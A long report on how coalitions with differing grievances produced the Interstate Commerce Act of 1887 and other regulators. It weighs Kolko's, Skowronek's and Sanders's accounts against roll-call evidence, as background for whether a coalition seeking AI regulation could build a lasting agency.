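# How coalitions with different grievances build lasting regulators, and whether an AI coalition could

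## The question, the three historians and what counts as a lasting regulator

A regulator is a public body with legal power to make or enforce rules on private firms. Several of the best-known American regulators grew out of coalitions, meaning groups that worked together on a law despite having different complaints and final aims. Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) in 1887 to oversee the railroads, after years of pressure from farmers, merchants and others who agreed that the railroads treated them badly but agreed on little else. Such alliances rarely last long. Some members get what they wanted and leave, others discover that their aims conflict, and elections change who holds power. The question is whether groups that dislike the same industry for different reasons can create an agency that outlives their alliance.

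The artificial intelligence industry has made this a current question. AI safety advocates fear that machines more capable than people will escape human control and kill everyone. Labor unions fear that employers will use AI to replace their members. Opponents of data centers, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, do not want one near their homes using up water, raising electric bills and spoiling the countryside. *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry*, published in the newsletter Understanding AI in the spring of 2026, doubted that these groups would combine, since some critics of AI regard extinction warnings as industry hype and some safety advocates think complaints about water use are greatly exaggerated. Labor is also divided. In September 2026, unions and AI companies formed a joint group to work with governments on data center standards, as Nichols (2026)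 reported in *AI giants, unions join forces for data center fight*.

Congress has created no AI regulator. When the Senate entered its last week before the November 2026 elections, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing was a weak one on consumers' electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026). Any answer about an AI coalition is therefore a forecast, and the older coalitions are the best evidence for it.

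### A statute or a commission

A legislature can restrain an industry without a regulator by writing a rule into a statute, for instance that railroads must charge reasonable rates, and leaving the courts to apply it. A shipper who thinks a rate is too high sues, and a judge or jury decides. Alternatively, the legislature can state an aim and appoint a standing body of officials to work out what that aim requires, with power to investigate firms, hear complaints and issue orders. In the United States that body has often been an independent commission, which the political scientist Hiroshi Okayama describes as a court-like agency with several members whom the president cannot remove at will.

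State railroad laws showed the practical difference. Illinois once let juries decide the damages a railroad owed for overcharging. The state's supreme court later observed that people would disagree about what rate was fair, so a railroad could never be certain it was complying, and it upheld the new law that set up a commission. According to an account from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, courts struck down state railroad laws that had no commission and let juries penalize any rate they thought unreasonable. A commission gave a railroad some idea in advance of what it could charge, so it was not simply the tougher choice. This matters to the dispute over who wanted commissions.

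The Progressives, reformers of the early twentieth century, preferred agencies because they thought courts and legislatures were incompetent. Tushnet (2021) sets out their reasoning in *The Pasts & Futures of the Administrative State*. Courts saw only the cases that people brought. A judge could hold a railroad liable for failing to give its workers safe equipment for coupling cars, but could not order the railroads to install a particular coupling system, even when engineers knew which one was best. Legislators also lacked expertise, and they tended to take up a problem only once voters cared about it, after much of the damage was done. An agency staffed by professionals could look for problems before they became political issues.

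*From classical to progressive liberalism* (Foster and Warren, 2024) instead explains the preference for agencies in terms of power. Nineteenth-century farmers' and workers' movements mostly wanted clear rules in statutes and more farmers and workers in office, rather than expert agencies. Expert agencies appealed to the liberals of the day, typically educated urban professionals, who disliked the power of the new corporations and also feared working-class majorities.

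Foster and Warren model this formally with two groups, populists (farmers and workers) and liberals, who would both gain from policy less friendly to business. Each group makes offers to a member of Congress in return for a change in policy. If the two form a coalition, their offers are certain to reach the legislator; otherwise the offers get through only with some probability. The game has two rounds, and the policy set in the first changes how much weight the legislator gives each group in the second. A law that curbs business makes the populists stronger. The liberals expect them to use that strength to pull policy further than liberals want, so they refuse the alliance, even though both groups would have gained from the first law.

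An agency gets them out of this. Its credentialed staff share the liberals' preferences and have influence of their own in Congress, so the liberals can afford to let the populists grow stronger. The bargain also becomes easier to strike as the existing policy tilts further toward business. Foster and Warren use this to explain why liberals came round to regulation in the 1890s, a decade of giant mergers and of the Pullman railroad strike. (The timing suits the laws of the 1910s better than it suits 1887.)

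In their model, Foster and Warren assume that the agency, once established, always has enough influence in Congress to stop a later legislator from undoing it. That is reasonable for explaining why partners who distrust each other would settle on an agency, but it leaves open whether the agency lasts, which matters most here.

They also confine their argument to independent agencies, which the law now protects less than it did. The 1914 law creating the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) allowed the president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld such protection in 1935. In June 2026 the Court overturned that decision by six votes to three and approved President Trump's firing of the commissioner Rebecca Slaughter, as NPR reported in *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). A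 coalition writing an AI law now could still ask for a commission with several members serving fixed terms. But if a president can replace those members at will, the commission gives less assurance to partners worried about who will run it in five years.

### Three tests

In this report, a lasting regulator is one that still exists, still has its legal powers and still uses them against the firms it oversees after the coalition that created it has lost power. Existence is the easiest of these conditions to check but the least informative.

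In 1897, for example, the Supreme Court held that Congress had never given the ICC power to set railroad rates. The commissioners kept their offices and salaries and went on collecting reports from the railroads, but they could no longer tell a railroad what to charge. If survival were the only test, the ICC would have counted as a success in 1898.

The test of use is needed because a regulator can be captured, meaning that it serves the interests of the firms it is meant to regulate. A captured agency may still have a large budget and every power Congress gave it. This test is also the hardest to apply. An agency may bring few cases because it has become lenient or because the industry has learned to obey, and the number of cases alone doesn't show which. Better evidence is what the agency ordered firms to do against their wishes, and whether they fought the orders in court and in Congress.

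An agency can also pass in one decade and fail in the next. The ICC recovered its power over rates in the early twentieth century and closed only in 1995, long after the farmers and merchants of 1887 had died. It makes more sense to judge an agency by how it performed in the years after its coalition broke up than by whether it still exists. A regulator that passes all three tests may still be unwise, since it can enforce a bad rule vigorously for fifty years.

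### The setting: railroads, farmers and a thin federal government

Three of the four historical cases have their roots in the Gilded Age, the decades of fast industrial growth after the Civil War, or in the Progressive Era that followed it. Railroads were the first industry to operate on a national scale. *Escaping the Periphery* (Maggor 2024) describes them as the country's largest enterprises and its fastest-growing sector, with much of the money for the western lines coming from investors in the East and in Europe. A farmer in Iowa or Texas depended on these outside-financed railroads to ship his wheat or cotton to distant markets, and where only one line ran within reach of his wagon, he had to pay whatever rate it charged.

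Farmers were also losing ground to industry, and they organized through the Grangers in the 1870s, then the Greenback Party, the Farmers' Alliances and the Populist Party. They demanded limits on freight rates, a ban on monopolies, government control of the money supply and, in some industries, public ownership. They may have overstated how much the railroads and moneylenders were to blame. In a review of the period's history published by the Independent Institute, another free-market think tank, an economist argues that farmers often blamed monopoly wrongly. This hardly matters for the politics, since people form coalitions around what they believe has been done to them.

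Washington had few means to respond. The political scientist Stephen Skowronek (1982), in *Building a new American state*, calls the national government of the time a "state of courts and parties", in which judges and party organizations did the work that agencies do elsewhere. His opening chapter, *The new state and American political development* (1982), begins with the novelist H. G. Wells, who wrote in 1906 that the typical American had no "sense of the state".

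More recent historians have qualified this picture. The states had been managing transport for decades. In 1841 Ohio, which ran its own canals, charged two to four times as much to carry New York salt as Ohio salt, to protect local producers. Maggor recounts that Illinois set up a railroad commission in 1871 and that Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin soon copied it. Tushnet cites the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who found scattered national regulation going back to the early republic. The men who designed the ICC therefore had working models to look at. "Weak" fairly describes the federal government's capacity to supervise a national industry, but not American government as a whole.

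### Three explanations

Kolko, Skowronek and Sanders wrote about almost the same forty years, from 1877 to the First World War, and came to different conclusions about where regulation came from. (Only Kolko was a historian by profession; the other two are political scientists who write history.)

Until the 1960s the usual account, as Harbeson (1967) summarized it in *Railroads and Regulation, 1877–1916*, was that farmers and other shippers demanded railroad regulation and the railroads bitterly resisted it. Gabriel Kolko (1965) argued instead, in *Railroads and Regulations, 1877-1916*, that the railroads encouraged federal regulation because they could not keep rates and profits stable by agreements among themselves and expected regulation to do so. On this view, a regulator survives its coalition because the industry finds it useful, and it would probably fail the test of use.

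Skowronek studies what the government was able to build, regardless of who demanded it. He argues that new agencies do not appear automatically when industrial society needs them. Reformers have to win them through political struggle, and the existing courts and parties shape both the struggle and the result. He applies this argument to the civil service and the army as well as the railroads, which strengthens it, because farmers' complaints about freight rates cannot explain how the army changed. He finds only patchwork up to 1900, and the independent commission wins out over the next two decades.

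Elizabeth Sanders argues in *Roots of Reform* (1999) that organized farmers in the South, Midwest and West pushed through most of the laws that extended national control over private economic power. They reached out to urban workers as fellow producers with a common enemy in northeastern capital, although organized labor gave them little support at the polls. Sanders was arguing against a school of thought that Friedman (2000), reviewing her book, traces to Kolko's *The Triumph of Conservatism* (1963), which left scholars highly suspicious of Progressive reform.

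In Sanders's account, the farmers wanted Congress, not bureaucracies, to write the rules, and most unions were wary of government in either form. But the farmer-labor alliance was too weak to control Congress at the decisive moments, and presidents, Republicans from the industrial regions and some progressives steered the laws toward commissions. The coalition got its laws in a form that neither of its main partners had asked for. This is close to what one would expect from Foster and Warren's model, which builds on Sanders's work.

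Kolko and Sanders cannot both be right about who pushed for regulation, but Skowronek could be right alongside either of them, since demands from farmers or railroads would have had to pass through the same courts and parties. If Kolko is right, the thing to watch in AI is what the companies ask Congress for. If Sanders is right, it is whether the coalition partners can together hold a majority in Congress, and if Skowronek is right, it is the judges, including the six who decided the FTC case.

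### The choice of cases

The cases are railroads, antitrust law, food and drugs, and nuclear power. In each, a mix of groups pressed for federal action, the fight created or remade a regulator, and there is enough evidence to debate what each group wanted. Nuclear power falls well outside the period the three historians cover, but it belongs here because the groups involved in the 1970s, including worried scientists, local opponents of particular plants, and unions split over construction jobs, are the closest match to the AI coalition.

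These cases are mostly ones where something got built, because a coalition that fell apart before Congress passed anything left no agency to study. They can show how an agency kept or lost its powers, and which partners were still defending it by then, but not how often coalitions succeed. The clearest failure among them is the Populist defeat of 1896, when farmers failed to bring enough industrial workers with them. A fair sample would probably contain many more such failures.

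## How the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 was assembled

Congress considered more than 150 railroad bills over nearly twenty years before it passed one, according to vLex's encyclopedia entry *Interstate Commerce Act*. Many people wanted to restrain the railroads, but they had suffered from different practices, and a rule that helped one group could cost another money.

### The complaints

Farmers complained about local rates. Railroads cut their rates in cities where they competed, and made up the loss at the small stations in between, which had only one line. Senator James F. Wilson of Iowa gave his colleagues an example in a December 1886 speech, included in *Light on the Law* (1887), a reference book from the trade paper *Railway Age*. Drought had left eastern Iowa short of corn, while the west of the state had a large crop. Western corn sold in Chicago for 3 to 6 cents a bushel less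 than eastern Iowa farmers paid for corn at home, although Chicago was farther away. The state's livestock breeders asked the railroads for a lower local rate but did not get one, and farmers sold their animals in a depressed market.

Merchants in Iowa trading towns such as Dubuque had complained earlier that cheap long-distance rates sent grain past them to Chicago. New York merchants thought the same kind of pricing favored their competitors elsewhere, and in 1879 they got the state to investigate. *With Iron Interlaced*, Strub's short history of early railroad regulation, reports that the inquiry found rate discrimination, favors to monopolies and "watered" stock, meaning shares issued for more than the company's property was worth.

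Independent oil producers in Pennsylvania had a narrower complaint. The railroads were giving secret discounts to John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil, which could already undersell the independents. John Reagan, a Texas congressman, led the fight in the House, and one historian whom Strub cites traces his first bill directly to the oilmen's campaign.

Southern members of Congress said little about their own railroads, so the South is easy to overlook. Poole and Rosenthal (1993), in *The Enduring Nineteenth-Century Battle for Economic Regulation*, suggest that nobody needed to persuade them. Northern investors had taken over many Southern lines after the Civil War, so a law against the railroads promised the region lower rates and some money back from the North.

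The railroads had a complaint too, mostly about one another. A building boom in the early 1880s left too many lines chasing the same freight, and a rate war that the New York Central started had cut rates by a fifth by 1886. Senator Shelby Cullom of Illinois told the Senate that the companies had come round to some national law because they could not protect themselves from each other. They were in no hurry, however. The president of one eastern line wanted Congress to appoint fifteen commissioners first, to study the question until the following October. (Wilson said this simply meant delay.)

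### Pools, rebates and the price of a short trip

A pool was an agreement among competing railroads to divide the traffic, or the money it earned, in fixed shares, so that no company gained by luring customers from the others. Pools kept failing because members could secretly undercut each other. Even so, Senator Orville Platt of Connecticut, who defended pools, estimated that they covered nine-tenths of interstate railroad business.

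A rebate was a discount, usually secret, that a railroad gave a favored customer. Two oil refiners might pay the same posted rate, and the railroad would then return part of the larger refiner's payment.

Long-and-short-haul discrimination meant charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same track. An example with invented numbers shows why a railroad would do this. Suppose a line runs from Railton, a city 500 miles from a port, through Millbrook, a farm town 200 miles from the port. Two other railroads also serve Railton, but Millbrook has only this one. Each place ships 1,000 carloads of wheat a year. Competition holds the Railton rate to $30 a car, while Millbrook pays $45. Fuel and crew cost the railroad $25 for each Railton car and $12 for each Millbrook car. That leaves $5 from each Railton car and $33 from each Millbrook car, or $38,000 a year in total, to put toward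 debts and track repairs.

Now suppose Congress forbids the railroad to charge more for the shorter trip.

| What the railroad does (invented figures) | Millbrook pays per car | Railton pays per car | Left over in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the ban | $45 | $30 | $38,000 |
| Cuts the Millbrook rate | $30 | $30 | $23,000 |
| Stops carrying Railton's wheat | $45 | Must use another line | $33,000 |
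| Agrees with the other two lines to raise the Railton rate | $45 | $45 | $53,000 |

The Millbrook farmer hopes for a lower rate. On these figures, though, the railroad would rather give up Railton's wheat, which would do nothing for Millbrook and leave Railton with one fewer line. The railroad does best if all three companies raise the Railton rate together, but they would probably need a pool to keep it up. So a short-haul rule might lower the short rate or raise the long one, depending partly on what Congress did about pools.

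### State laws and the Wabash decision

The states acted first. Iowa hesitated for more than a decade because it needed eastern investors to build its lines, then in 1874 limited the gap between long-haul and short-haul rates. Illinois took a similar course. These were the Granger laws. The Supreme Court upheld this kind of state control in *Munn v. Illinois* in 1877, but according to the National Archives' *Milestone Documents*, the state rules and commissions proved ineffective and sometimes corrupt.

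On October 25, 1886, in the Wabash case, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law against long-and-short-haul discrimination, holding that only Congress could regulate commerce between the states. Illinois could still control the rate from one Illinois town to another, but not the rate on wheat going from Illinois to New York. The ruling freed the trunk lines to the East, whose traffic crossed state borders, from state rate laws, which now applied mainly to local railroads in farm country.

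Kolko largely rejected the claim that Wabash forced Congress to act, since both chambers already wanted a law and were arguing only about its form. Poole and Rosenthal reached the same view from reading the debates. The decision probably had a smaller effect. Before the October decision, a farm-state member who disliked the proposed compromise could vote it down and still have a state law, however feeble, to fall back on. Afterward, if the bill failed, no government would control interstate rates. It is impossible to tell from the votes how much this mattered, because the text of the bill also changed between July and January.

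### Reagan's bill and Cullom's bill

Reagan, a former postmaster general of the Confederacy, pressed for a railroad law for about a decade, and it took years for a stable group of supporters to form. Poole and Rosenthal placed each member of Congress on a scale based on his whole voting record, then checked how well the scale predicted the railroad votes. On three votes in 1878, it correctly predicted 66 to 68 percent of members' votes, compared with 54 to 58 percent for guessing that everyone had sided with the majority. On two votes in January 1885 about setting up a commission, it correctly predicted 88 and 91 percent. By then railroad regulation had become part of the ordinary division between parties and regions.

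Supporters of regulation also disagreed about racial discrimination by railroads, and the House voted on the issue eight times in December 1884. Most Democrats were on the losing side of the first vote, on a ban, and four of the other votes were decided by majorities of 51 or 52 percent. The House still passed a railroad bill in January 1885, and the Senate passed Cullom's bill that year, but the two chambers could not agree.

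As speaker of the Illinois House, Cullom had helped pass the state's railroad commission law, as the Cato Institute notes. He wanted commissioners who would serve long enough to become students of transportation. Reagan wanted Congress to name the forbidden practices and let anyone harmed by them go to court. One senator complained that juries often awarded five or ten times as much against a railroad as against anyone else. The two camps were closer than they looked, though, because some of Reagan's supporters had been saying since 1884 that they could accept a commission if the law spelled out the bans.

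In 1886 each chamber again passed its own version. The Senate passed Cullom's bill on May 12 by 47 votes to 4. On July 30 the House chose Reagan's version over Cullom's by 134 to 104, then passed it by 192 to 41, according to Union College's *Interstate Commerce Act*, which reprints an old account of the proceedings. Six members, three from each chamber, had to combine the two bills. The last column of the table shows what went into the law, which the U.S. Congress titled *An act to regulate commerce*.

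| Subject | Reagan's House bill | Cullom's Senate bill | The Act of 1887 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic covered | Interstate freight by rail | Freight and passengers, including some joint rail-and-water routes | As in Cullom's bill |
| Rebates and unequal rates | Banned | Banned where circumstances were "substantially similar" | As in Cullom's bill |
| Higher charge for a shorter trip | Banned whenever the longer trip included the shorter | Banned where circumstances were similar and the trips shared a starting point or destination; the commission could grant exemptions | Reagan's wider reach, with Cullom's "similar circumstances"; exemptions only after an investigation |
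| Pools | Banned, with each day a separate offense | Left for the commission to study | As in Reagan's bill |
| Publishing rates | Posted in every depot; five days' notice of increases | Filed with the commission, which decided how much to publish; ten days' notice | Posted in every depot and filed with the commission; ten days' notice |
| Enforcement | Lawsuits in state or federal courts; no commission | Five commissioners, backed by federal courts | The shipper's choice of the commission or a federal lawsuit, but not both |
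| Largest fine per offense | $2,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 |

Cullom told the Senate that apart from the pooling ban the result was "practically the Senate bill". He had reason to say so, since he was addressing senators who had voted for that bill, and he left out some real concessions. Shippers could bypass the commission, and a railroad that lost in court had to pay the shipper's lawyer. But most of the structure came from the Senate's side, and Reagan's supporters had to give up the right to sue under the new law in state courts.

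The commission could summon witnesses, demand a company's books and investigate a complaint from anyone, including a farmers' society or a state railroad commission, even if the complainant had lost nothing. It could order a railroad to stop a practice or repay a customer. If the railroad refused, the commission or the customer had to ask a federal judge to enforce the order, and the judge would treat the commission's findings as correct unless the railroad disproved them. Because the act did not plainly empower the commission to set rates, the Supreme Court ruled in 1897 that it could not.

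### The fight over pools and the final votes

Platt, one of the Senate's three negotiators, refused to sign the agreement because it banned pooling. He argued that without pools the railroads would immediately fall into a general rate war, and that the short-haul clause would stop them from recovering their losses at local stations. He read out testimony from Charles Francis Adams, a railroad executive and former state regulator, who predicted that forced competition would bankrupt all but three or four big companies and that the survivors would merge into one. Platt also had a letter from the economist Arthur Hadley, who reported that Belgium, Germany and Austria had found pools to be the only reliable way to stop discrimination. Platt thought the Senate's original plan, to let the commission study pools before Congress outlawed them, was common sense.

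Cullom answered that publishing rates would serve the same purpose as the pools. A railroad could cut a rate immediately but had to give ten days' notice before raising it again, which he expected to discourage reckless cuts. Wilson said that the pools had never held and that their members routinely cheated. Neither man really answered the point about mergers, and nothing in the Act prevented railroads from merging.

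The Senate accepted the agreement on January 14, 1887, by 43 votes to 15, and the House followed on January 21 by 219 to 41. President Grover Cleveland signed it on February 4. Poole and Rosenthal report that 22 percent of voting New England members supported the House bill when it passed in July, and half supported the final compromise. In the Middle Atlantic states the share rose from 54 to 75 percent. In the former Confederacy it fell from 98 to 91 percent, probably because some Southerners thought Reagan had given away too much.

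Gilligan, Marshall and Weingast argue in *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice* (1989) that the Act gave some benefits to railroads and others to short-haul shippers because it needed a majority in both the House and the Senate, where the same interests had different levels of influence. Historians still dispute whose interests the Act mainly served.

### "Substantially similar circumstances"

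Reagan's short-haul ban was unconditional, but the final clause applied only to trips "under substantially similar circumstances and conditions". On January 10, four days before the Senate voted, several senators tried to get Cullom to explain what that phrase meant.

Cullom said the clause applied to the total charge, not the rate per mile. On this reading, the railroad in the invented example could lawfully charge $30 from both towns, although Millbrook would be paying 15 cents a mile and Railton 6. He said that every negotiator from both chambers understood the clause this way, and he blamed opponents of the bill for spreading the per-mile reading.

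Cullom was much less clear about competition. John Mitchell of Oregon asked about the railroad from San Francisco to Portland. Steamships ran between the two cities and held down the through rate, but they did not serve the inland towns along the way. Mitchell asked whether a trip between two of those towns was "substantially similar" to the whole journey. Cullom replied that the words were very important and that a court or the commission would have to interpret them. He added that the commission could grant an exemption whatever they decided.

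The two ways out affected farmers very differently. Under the exemption, a railroad that wanted to charge Millbrook more than Railton had to apply to the commission and make its case. But if competition alone made circumstances dissimilar, the ban did not apply and the railroad needed no permission. Competition at the far end was usually why the long trip was cheaper, so on that reading the clause would miss most of the cases farmers had been complaining about.

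George Hoar of Massachusetts objected to the new clause on behalf of merchants. Boston was 150 to 250 miles farther than New York from the farms that supplied its export trade, and the railroads gave a 5 percent rebate on goods for export so that Boston could compete. Hoar feared that the clause would force the railroads to give Worcester and Springfield the same low rate or abandon the export trade. Cullom asked whether he objected to lower rates. Hoar replied that the railroads could not survive on them, and asked whether the trade of the country's second port should depend on whether five commissioners happened to think it a special case.

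Because the wording of the short-haul clause was left open, people who wanted opposite things could vote for it. Wilson told the Senate that the clause was mainly there to protect the people of intermediate towns from paying for the railroads' mismanagement. A senator worried about a port could point to the phrase "similar circumstances" or to the exemptions. Cullom said the clause only stated in specific terms what the rule of "reasonable and just" rates already required. The pooling ban could not be read in such different ways, and it was the reason Platt didn't sign the agreement. He also disliked the short-haul change, but said he would have accepted it.

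This doesn't show that anyone chose the words because they were vague. The phrase was already in Cullom's bill in May, before there was any bargain, and he insisted that its meaning was perfectly clear. The negotiators kept the phrase but removed another of his limits on the ban, the requirement that the two trips share a starting point or destination. Reagan's side may have expected most exceptions to go through the exemption procedure, or may have settled for what it could get.

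The Act had left the meaning of its short-haul clause open, and the commissioners recalled in an early report (held in reprint by the National Library of New Zealand) that the question came up as soon as they organized. They had to decide whether competition made circumstances dissimilar, which kinds of competition did, and whether a railroad could judge this for itself or had to ask first. Railroads petitioned for relief at once. The commissioners' first official order suspended the clause for a group of Southern lines, and on April 23, eighteen days after the Act took effect, they suspended it for the transcontinental railroads. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the largest of the commission's questions in 1897, when it held that competition did make circumstances dissimilar.

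## Who was behind the 1887 Act: the evidence for Kolko and for Sanders

Kolko credits the railroads with the Interstate Commerce Act, and Sanders credits the farmers. They can disagree so completely partly because a group can be "behind" a law in several ways. It can ask for the law, decide what it says, or benefit from it afterward. Each of these leaves different evidence, and a group that did one didn't necessarily do the others.

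### Kolko's railroad men

Kolko found that only one railroad pool worked in the decade before the Act, the Southern Railway and Steamship Association. The others could not take cheating members to court because judges would not enforce the pooling agreements. Kolko argued that managers turned to the federal government for this reason. In his view, the railroads pressed harder for federal regulation than farmers or other shippers did, both in 1887 and for almost thirty years afterward.

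Much of Kolko's evidence comes from railroad managers. *The Progressive Era*, in which the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard retells Kolko's argument, quotes an observer of the time who thought most managers saw only one practicable cure for unfair rates, "a confederation of the railroads under governmental sanction and control". In other words, they wanted legal pools backed by the government.

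Railroad executives also testified in New York before the Senate committee that produced Cullom's bill. The political scientist Scott James studied the transcripts in *A Party System Perspective on the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887* (1992). He found that railroad men, merchants' organizations and railroad experts broadly agreed on having a commission and on a short-haul rule that allowed exceptions, but agreed much less about the commission's powers. This supports Kolko, since the Act contained both. But the merchants wanted these things too, and most of the witnesses opposed legalizing pools. Albert Fink, who ran the pool of the big eastern lines, spoke in favor of legalizing them, as did the lawyer for the New York Board of Trade.

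The letters are harder to interpret. In one that Kolko uses, Charles Francis Adams, the railroad president who predicted ruin without pools, told a Massachusetts congressman that the aim should be a measure that sounded good and did no harm. Adams was trying to limit the damage from a law he thought was coming, which is different from wanting to be regulated. A historian who reads only the railroads' side of the correspondence could easily confuse the two.

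Kolko also argues that railroads wanted to escape state regulation. He writes that railroad men considered federal regulation a blessing compared with the old rate wars and the harsher state legislatures and commissions. He says this about the Progressive Era, and it suits that period better than 1887. The Wabash decision had already freed interstate traffic from state rate laws, so by January 1887 a railroad that only wanted to escape Illinois's rate laws on that traffic had done so, and would have been better off if Congress did nothing. The Act also left traffic within a single state to that state, so it didn't replace the states' many rules with a single federal one.

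Edward Purcell's *Ideas and Interests* (1967) disputes the claim that the railroads led the movement. Purcell found that merchants, oil producers and other businessmen asked for federal help because the new national economy threatened each of them in a particular way. He credited a combination of many groups rather than farmers or businessmen as a body. The oilmen fit his account well, since the campaign started with them rather than with railroads or farmers. According to *The Progressive Era*, James Hopkins, a Democratic congressman from Pittsburgh, introduced the bill that began the effort in 1876 for the independent oil producers of western Pennsylvania, mainly to outlaw rebates.

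### Sanders's farm districts

Sanders sorts congressional districts by how industrial their local economies were. She distinguishes a manufacturing core, a periphery that sold crops and raw materials, and a mixed group she calls diverse, and counts how each voted on the railroad bills. The periphery backed Reagan's version and the core backed Cullom's. In her account, farmers feared that the railroads would win over a few commissioners in Washington.

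Six years before Sanders's book appeared, Poole and Rosenthal broke down the House vote of July 30, 1886, in which members chose between the two bills.

| Members voting | For Reagan's bill | For Cullom's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats, South and border states | 69 | 2 |
| Democrats, Midwest | 40 | 1 |
| Democrats, Northeast and far West | 10 | 14 |
| Republicans, South and border states | 2 | 3 |
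| Republicans, Midwest | 11 | 27 |
| Republicans, Northeast and far West | 1 | 56 |

(Two votes are missing, one on each side, probably those of the House's two Greenback-Labor members.)

The former Confederate states voted 57 to 4 for Reagan's bill. Without their votes, it would have lost 100 to 77. This support is hard to explain on Kolko's account. He suggests that Southern merchants opposed regulation and, as Poole and Rosenthal point out, does not comment on the region's broad support for it. The South was poor and mostly agricultural, so the vote fits Sanders's map.

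The farm states of the Midwest fit Sanders's account less well. Reagan's bill got only 56 percent of the vote in the Granger states that Poole and Rosenthal call West North Central, a group that includes Iowa, Kansas, Minnesota, Missouri and Nebraska. The few members voting from California, Oregon, Colorado and Nevada, where mines and farms mattered far more than factories, all preferred Cullom's bill.

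Party accounts for a good deal of this. James looked at the Midwestern districts among the third of all districts with the most valuable farm output. On a vote three days earlier, also a choice between Reagan's text and Cullom's, the districts with Republican members favored Cullom's by 56 percentage points, and those with Democratic members opposed it by 57. So congressmen from districts growing the same crops could vote in opposite ways. Elections also often changed a district's party in these years without changing its farms or railroads. In 1884 the Republicans took 43 seats from the Democrats and lost 18 to them.

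A Southern congressman's vote also may not show what Southern farmers wanted. Many of those farmers were Black, and white Democrats were shutting them out of elections by force, fraud and law. Some of the Southern vote may reflect what white landowners, merchants and lawyers thought about Northern capital. Sanders can correctly reply that these men also made their living from crops that went to market by rail, but that changes the claim from one about a farmers' movement to one about a farming region.

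Purcell gives the best account of who asked for the law, because the demand came from many places and began with oil producers. Of the two main rival accounts, Sanders's is much closer to the truth than Kolko's. The farming regions, especially the South, supplied the votes that kept Reagan's bill alive for years, which oil producers and New York merchants could not have done. The evidence shows at most that many railroad managers came to accept a law, provided it suited them.

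### Economic interests against political loyalties

The roll calls can also show whether members voted according to how the railroads were treating their districts. Thomas Gilligan, William Marshall and Barry Weingast, who wrote *Regulation and the theory of legislative choice*, expected three sets of interests. Railroads wanted high rates on long and short trips, so they disliked the pooling ban and the short-haul rule, and they preferred a commission to the courts. All shippers supported the pooling ban and preferred the courts. But they split on the short-haul rule, because shippers beyond Chicago already had competing lines for their long trips and could lose if long rates rose.

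To test this, they represented the interests by the amount of railroad capital, the railroads' rate of return, the value of farmland, and indicators for rail centers and for districts north and west of Chicago. They then estimated how each measure changed the odds that a member voted for Reagan's bill over Cullom's in July 1886, and for the compromise in January 1887.

The July vote came out as they expected. Members from places with valuable farmland leaned toward Reagan's bill, while those from places with more railroad capital, higher railroad profits or a location beyond Chicago leaned against it. Their theory also predicted that railroads would favor the January compromise, since it gave them a commission. But when Poole and Rosenthal re-ran the analysis with small corrections, members from places with more railroad capital and higher profits were less likely to vote for the compromise,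 which also counts against Kolko. In Connecticut and Rhode Island, where railroads were especially profitable, the estimated chance of a yes vote fell below one half.

Poole and Rosenthal then added their scale based on members' voting records. On the July vote, which was decided by a 56 percent majority, the economic measures alone correctly predicted 81 percent of members' votes, the scale alone 92 percent, and the two together 96 percent. The January vote passed by such a large margin that guessing "yes" for every member was right 83 percent of the time, and none of the models improved on that by more than a percentage point.

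A simpler version of the scale, built from 161 earlier votes in the same Congress, predicted railroad votes just as well as the original. Only four of those 161 votes were about railroads, so the original's accuracy doesn't seem to depend on the railroad votes that went into it.

Their explanation is partly that many members could not have worked out what a given clause would do in their own districts. A single district might contain some shippers who could use a river instead and others who depended on one railroad, and that railroad might be a short local line whose owners hated the trunk lines as much as anyone. In *Congress and Railroad Regulation* (1994), Poole and Rosenthal add that voting with one's usual allies gave voters useful information even if they never understood the bill. Members could also trade a railroad vote for help on silver or the gold standard. In 1884 Abram Hewitt,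 a New York Democrat, told the House that "men of business in New York despair of wise legislation" from it, and put the railroad bill in the same category as its votes on money.

This evidence counts more against the idea of narrow railroad interests than against Sanders. Poole and Rosenthal call their scale a measure of basic preferences, or ideology, but in these years its main axis matches almost exactly how often a member voted with the majority of Southern Democrats. They accept that the conflict between South and North may have come from general economic conditions. A scale that runs from the cotton South to industrial New England is similar to Sanders's division between periphery and core. The main disagreement is that Sanders thinks farmers wanted particular things from the railroad bill, whereas Poole and Rosenthal think the bill was part of a long-running conflict. The split among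 Midwestern farm districts suggests that Poole and Rosenthal are right about many individual members.

### New York and the choice of a commission

James thinks that the war was mainly between parties, and that the prize was the presidency.

His best example is the vote of July 27, 1886, which earlier scholars had mostly ignored. Frank Hiscock, a Republican leader from New York, moved to replace Reagan's text with Cullom's. The Speaker told him that a vote between the two bills was already coming, but in that vote Republicans would have had to vote against a railroad bill. Hiscock's motion would let them vote for one and make Democrats vote against it, which many constituents might mistake for a vote against any railroad regulation. Reagan protested that the motion was evasive, and it failed by 126 to 102.

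Electoral risk also seems to have affected members' views on a commission. In January 1885, Democrats with safe seats opposed adding one to Reagan's bill by 54 points, while Democrats who had won by 5 points or less opposed it by 27. Republicans from all kinds of districts, including farm districts, wanted a commission, so a Democrat in a close race had a reason to compromise.

In 1884 Cleveland carried New York, the closest state, by little more than a thousand votes, and without it he would have lost the presidency. James's later chapter, *Swing States, Business Mugwumps, and the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887*, opens with a speech from the convention that nominated him. The speaker estimated that New York had about 600,000 certain Democrats, 580,000 certain Republicans, and 100,000 voters who cared nothing for either party and would decide the election. These included the Mugwumps, Republicans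 who had deserted their own candidate for Cleveland. James cites a study of 410 New York Mugwumps, which found that more than 60 percent were businessmen or lawyers and that most of the businessmen were merchants.

New York's merchants wanted a commission and a flexible short-haul rule. So in James's account, the Democrats passed Reagan's bill in July to satisfy their farm voters, then accepted the commission in January to keep New York in the 1888 election. President Cleveland made Augustus Schoonmaker, a longtime adviser, one of the first commissioners. In August 1887 Schoonmaker wrote to him from New York that business there was satisfactory, and that the public always connects prosperity or depression with the administration.

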